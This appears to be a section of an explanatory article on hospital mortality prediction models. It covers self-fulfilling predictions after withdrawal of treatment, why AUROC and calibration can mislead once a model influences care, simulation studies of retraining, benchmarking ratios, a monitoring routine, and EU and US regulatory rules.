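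*Early Warning Index for Patient Deteriorations in Hospitals* (Bertsimas, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combines the risks of ICU admission, an emergency team call and death into one index. The index may help a doctor decide whom to check first, but a manager counting beds needs separate predictions, because a patient receiving comfort care may have a high risk of death and no chance of going to the ICU.

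Staffing decisions require even more detail, such as how many patients are on ventilators. If each ventilated patient needs their own nurse and two other patients can share one, 11 ICU patients need between 5.5 and 11 nurses per shift. Alerts also add work. In the New Jersey study, the share of high-risk stays with a rapid response evaluation rose by 12.2 percentage points. A hospital that introduces alerts without enough staff to answer them could delay care for the patients who most need the rapid response team.

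Plans based on ordinary days can fail during an epidemic, because many patients' risks rise together and the errors no longer cancel out. If an influenza outbreak raised every risk in the example by half, the hospital would need 16 or 17 beds on average. The 16 beds that had been enough on 95% of days would then be too few on nearly half of days.

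## Monitoring a model once it influences care

Once doctors act on a model's predictions, those predictions affect which patients die, so the usual accuracy checks can mislead. The model can look accurate because predicting a death helped cause it, or inaccurate because the prediction led staff to prevent the death.

### Predictions that fulfil themselves

Suppose a model flags 100 intensive care patients as almost hopeless, although 30 of them would survive with full treatment. Partly because of the prediction, doctors and families withdraw treatment from 60 patients, all of whom die. Of the 40 who continue, 28 die, bringing the total to 88. A model that predicted 70% mortality, the true risk with full treatment, would then seem to underestimate deaths, while a prediction of 88% would look accurate. Retraining the model on these outcomes would raise its prediction to 88%. If the higher figure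 led to withdrawal for 80 of the next 100 such patients, 94 would die.

Of the first 100 patients, 18 died who would otherwise have survived, but the hospital can't tell which ones. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, an imaginary 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His doctors expect him to have a very poor quality of life at best, and they withdraw treatment after discussing it with his family. According to the paper, this can be a reasonable decision, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake.

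Jonathan Elmer and colleagues studied 2,391 patients at one US medical center who were comatose after cardiac arrest. At least three experts independently estimated each patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued, according to HealthDay's *Study Looks at Recovery Potential in Comatose Patients* (2025). Roughly 1,430 of the patients died after doctors withdrew life support. *Recovery potential in patients after cardiac arrest* (2025) reports that all the experts put the chance of recovery at 1% or more in 15.9% of these cases, and disagreed about whether it reached 1% in another 47.9%. The study shows that a death after withdrawal is weak evidence that the prognosis was right. It does not show that many of these patients would have recovered, because a 1% chance is very low and nobody can check the estimates.

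A model can learn this pessimism from the records. *Time to awakening and self-fulfilling prophecies after cardiac arrest* compared two methods in 1,254 patients, 29% of whom woke up. Logistic regression counted patients who died after treatment was withdrawn as having failed to wake. A Cox model, which predicts the time until an event, treated their outcomes as unknown from the moment of withdrawal. Logistic regression gave more pessimistic predictions for patients likely to have treatment withdrawn.

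In the 100-patient example, treating the outcome as unknown after withdrawal would give the correct risk of 70%, because the 40 patients who continued treatment were just as ill as the 60 who did not. In practice, doctors may withdraw treatment because of bad signs that aren't in the data, and the method would then underestimate the risk.

### Accurate models that harm patients

A model can harm patients while its AUROC improves. Suppose the hospital in the example has another 900 patients, each with a 10% risk of death. A model that separates them from the 100 flagged patients has an AUROC of 0.70 if everyone gets full treatment. With the 18 additional deaths, its AUROC rises to 0.74.

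Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when a model can harm patients and still predict accurately. In their hypothetical example, a cancer center wants to reduce overtreatment with radiotherapy. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor grows, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most. Patients with fast-growing tumors now die even sooner, which widens the survival gap between them and patients with slow-growing tumors and raises the model's AUROC.

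Their proofs cover a simple setting, in which a hospital used to treat either everyone or no one and now uses a model with one yes-or-no input to decide. Whether a change in AUROC is good news depends on the old policy and the new one:

| Whom the hospital treats now | Whom it treated before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
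| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| High-risk patients | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

Plans to ration ventilators resemble the first row, because they withhold treatment from patients who are expected to do badly. Alerts on a ward resemble the last row, so a falling AUROC can mean the alerts are working. In numerical experiments, the AUROC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. Real hospitals are more complicated than this setting, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend using the table only to judge a model retrospectively, when a hospital has introduced it without a proper test.

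Calibration has a similar problem. In the same setting, a model stays well calibrated after a hospital starts using it only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where the treatment makes no difference. A bedside model that stays perfectly calibrated may therefore be doing nothing to improve patients' outcomes.

### Models undermined by their own success

Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 30% risk of death, and the hospital sends an alert for any risk above 25%. Without alerts, 300 of them would die, but the alerts prompt early treatment that saves 100. The model now seems to overpredict, with 200 deaths against 300 expected. If an analyst retrains it on the new records, it will give similar patients a risk of 20%, which is below the alert threshold. The alerts stop, staff treat these patients later, and 300 of the next 1,000 die.

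*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) calls this the prediction paradox: using predictions to guide treatment changes the practice on which the predictions depended. The pneumonia patients with asthma looked safe for the same reason, although doctors' ordinary judgment, rather than a model, had led to their effective treatment.

Adding treatment as an input to the model does not always fix this problem. Van Geloven and colleagues tested PREDICT, a New Zealand model of heart disease and stroke, on a hypothetical 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication. Her predicted five-year risk is 15%, and it falls to 11% if the user enters that she does not take the medication. Stopping the medication would not make her safer. The prediction falls because people who take it tend to have a history of high blood pressure, which the model does not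 include.

Fitting a model only to treated patients doesn't solve the problem either. The same paper cites a review of 58 studies predicting outcomes for patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet 11 were meant to help doctors decide whether to start it. As with an ICU bed, that decision depends on the patient's risk both with and without the treatment, and these models can't estimate the risk without it.

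### Simulating retraining and several models at once

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated what happens when models influence the records used to train later models. The study, which appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023, used about 130,000 critical care admissions from Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and from MIMIC-IV. The researchers changed some patients' recorded outcomes to imitate the effect of a model that worked, but no doctor acted on the predictions.

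To study retraining, researchers divided the MIMIC-IV data into ten periods. They trained a model on one period to predict death after ICU admission and applied it to the next. They then assumed that doctors had prevented a fixed share of the deaths it correctly predicted, recorded those patients as survivors, and retrained the model. After each update, they set the threshold so that the model flagged 90% of the patients who died.

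Even when the model prevented only 5% of the deaths it had predicted, its AUROC was 0.74 after one round of retraining, compared with 0.82 for a model that had no effect on care. Its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly did not flag, was 0.27 instead of 0.44. Among 1,000 survivors, that would mean 730 false alarms instead of 560. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk.

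Another assumption may explain part of this surprisingly large loss from so few prevented deaths. To represent neglect of patients labelled as low-risk, the simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly expected to survive. In a unit with 1,000 patients and 80 deaths, using the model would prevent about four deaths, but the simulated neglect would add four to six. Preventing 50% of predicted deaths instead of 5% lowered the average specificity over all the rounds only from 0.48 to 0.41. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining damages a model even with little or no neglect, but hospitals should not treat the exact figures as a forecast.

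The researchers next considered a hospital that uses one model to prevent kidney injury and later builds another to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When using the kidney model prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of these deaths no longer appeared in the records. The new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54, but its AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83. A hospital that monitored AUROC alone could easily miss the drop in specificity. This time the model tended to overestimate risk, so analysts can't assume that the error always goes in the same direction.

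The final simulation ran the kidney and mortality models together. When doctors acted on one model's prediction, it counted the other model's earlier prediction for that patient as invalid. If doctors acted on 10% of correct warnings, this invalidated 141 of 23,053 mortality predictions. If they acted on 75%, it invalidated 6,962, and the share of mortality predictions that were both valid and correct fell from 0.49 to 0.35. This rule is too strict, because giving fluids to protect the kidneys may barely change a patient's risk of death. But it is sensible to recalculate a patient's risks after any major change in treatment.

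Other evidence favors retraining. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* applied a model built on emergency department data from 2016 and 2017 to the following six years. The model's average AUROC was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. Retraining every three months did no better. The predictions could not influence care, so the simulation tested only ordinary drift. A hospital that uses its model faces both problems, because the model becomes outdated and the new records for retraining it reflect its effects on care.

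### What happens to a benchmark trained on the same records

Self-fulfilling predictions can make avoidable deaths look normal. In the 100-patient example, 88 patients die at a hospital that follows the pessimistic model and 70 die at one that continues treatment:

| Records used to build the benchmark | Expected deaths | SMR, hospital that follows the model | SMR, hospital that continues treatment |
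|---|---|---|---|
| From before hospitals used the model | 70 | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| From hospitals that all follow the model | 88 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

With the newer benchmark, the first hospital's 18 additional deaths no longer show up as an excess. The second hospital appears unusually good, but a regulator who looks for high ratios would have no reason to investigate the first.

Successful alerts cause fewer problems for a benchmark than for a bedside model, because expected deaths are supposed to reflect typical current care. Suppose half of all hospitals use the alerts from the earlier example. Hospitals with alerts have 200 deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients and the others have 300, so a benchmark trained on all of them predicts 250. The SMRs, 0.80 with alerts and 1.20 without, correctly show the difference in care.

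The comparison fails if the alerts also change the benchmark's inputs. Earlier treatment could improve patients' first-day measurements, so that the benchmark predicts only 220 deaths at a hospital with alerts. The hospital's SMR would then be 0.91 instead of 0.80.

### A monitoring routine

Monitoring starts with a log of every prediction, including the time, the inputs, the model version and who saw the result. The log should also record what staff did next, and when and why they decided to limit treatment. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid recommending that health systems promptly start tracking patients affected by predictions. Without a log, analysts can't separate these patients from the rest when they retrain a model.

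Keeping a log only partly solves the problem. Vaid and colleagues tried retraining the model with an added input that showed whether doctors had acted on a prediction, and also without the patients whose doctors had acted on one. These changes mostly restored the AUPRC but not the specificity. A log also can't show what staff would have done without the prediction, since a doctor who gives antibiotics after an alert may already have decided to do so.

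The hospital should then compare observed and expected deaths in each unit and patient group, including groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity and diagnosis. It should examine flagged and unflagged patients separately, and do the same for patients with and without limits on their treatment. It also needs to track treatments and deaths directly, because a change in calibration alone doesn't show whether patients are doing better or worse.

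A comparison group whose care the model doesn't influence is the best way to find out which it is. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomized trial, which randomly selects the caregivers who can see the predictions. The model can still run in the background for the others, so that researchers can compare patients with the same predicted risk. Withholding alerts is ethical while nobody knows whether they help, but not once there is good evidence that they save lives. Nobody should withdraw treatment at random, though a trial could hide predictions of a high risk of death from some teams.

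The comparison group has to be large. A trial needs about 1,440 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 16%, and more if it randomizes whole wards. A small hospital would have to run the trial jointly with others. If a hospital can no longer justify withholding the alerts, it should keep an unaltered copy of the records from before it introduced them, although these will gradually become outdated.

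The organization comparing hospitals should freeze the benchmarking model separately from the bedside model, because the bedside model may need an urgent correction in one hospital, while the benchmark has to stay the same for every hospital until a planned update. The benchmark should not use the bedside model's predictions, or the alerts and team calls that follow from them, as inputs.

Finally, the hospital should decide in advance what will trigger an investigation or an update. Otherwise, staff may be tempted to recalibrate whenever the results look bad. It could start with rules such as these:

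| What the monitoring shows | Response |
|---|---|
| A new record system, or a sudden change in missing values | Check the inputs before interpreting any ratio |
| Fewer deaths than predicted among flagged patients, but not among those just below the threshold | Suspect that the alerts are working, and do not lower the predicted risks |
| Fewer deaths than predicted in both groups | Look for drift, and recalibrate if the data are sound |
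| More deaths among flagged patients, along with more withdrawal of treatment | Stop showing the prediction and review the cases |

The choice of statistical limits also affects the number of false alarms. A hospital system that checks 20 units every month makes 240 checks a year. Chance alone would cause about 12 false alarms a year with 95% limits, but only about one every two years with 99.8% limits. Some events call for action without any statistical test. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) mentions a hospital that temporarily turned off its sepsis alerts when Covid-19 changed their pattern. It also reports that Vaid and colleagues advise simulating a model's updating strategy at each hospital before using it there.

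### EU and US rules

The EU AI Act classifies emergency healthcare patient triage systems as high-risk in Annex III. The obligations for Annex III systems, which include automatic logging and human oversight, were due to start on August 2, 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postponed the obligations to December 2, 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

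An alert for patients already on a ward may come under the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, rather than those for emergency triage. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives August 2, 2028, as the date the product rules start to apply to AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by EU safety law. The amendment also extends the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), which could help hospitals check calibration by ethnic group.

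In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from that definition. The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. It replaces a 2022 version, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

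To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyze medical images or certain signals and patterns, it must work with medical information, it must support a health professional's decision, and it must allow the professional to independently review the basis for a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the last criterion, which is meant to ensure that professionals do not "rely primarily" on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient.

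A model used to alert a triage nurse that a patient must be seen immediately, or to call a rapid response team, is therefore likely to count as a device. Staff have little time to review how it produced the alert, and JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* lists time-critical use among the features that can bring software under FDA oversight. A score is more likely to qualify for the exclusion if a doctor uses it to plan the next day's care and can see its inputs and weights.

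A separate US rule, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, prohibits discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", which include simple scores as well as AI. It applies to organizations that receive federal health funding, including hospitals paid by Medicare. The compliance date is May 1, 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024). Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination, according to the *ACA Section 1557 Fact Sheet*.

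Almost every mortality model uses age, so hospitals will usually have to include any model that guides care in this review. The duty to identify tools may not cover SOFA, because none of its inputs directly measures race or age, even though it overestimated deaths among Black patients. The general ban on discrimination still applies to its use. In June 2026, the government said it would not enforce parts of the Section 1557 rule that a court had struck down. LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* explains that those parts concerned the definition of sex discrimination, so the section on decision tools appears to remain in force.

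Comparing hospitals after their patients have left seems to fall outside all of these rules. It does not triage emergency patients, so the EU's Annex III entry does not cover it. The Cures Act excludes software for administrative support of health care facilities, which probably includes benchmarking. According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, the Section 1557 provision concerns tools used in clinical care.

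These exemptions depend on how people use the predictions. If a hospital showed triage nurses the risks predicted by its benchmarking model, the rules for triage and decision support could apply, even though the algorithm had not changed.
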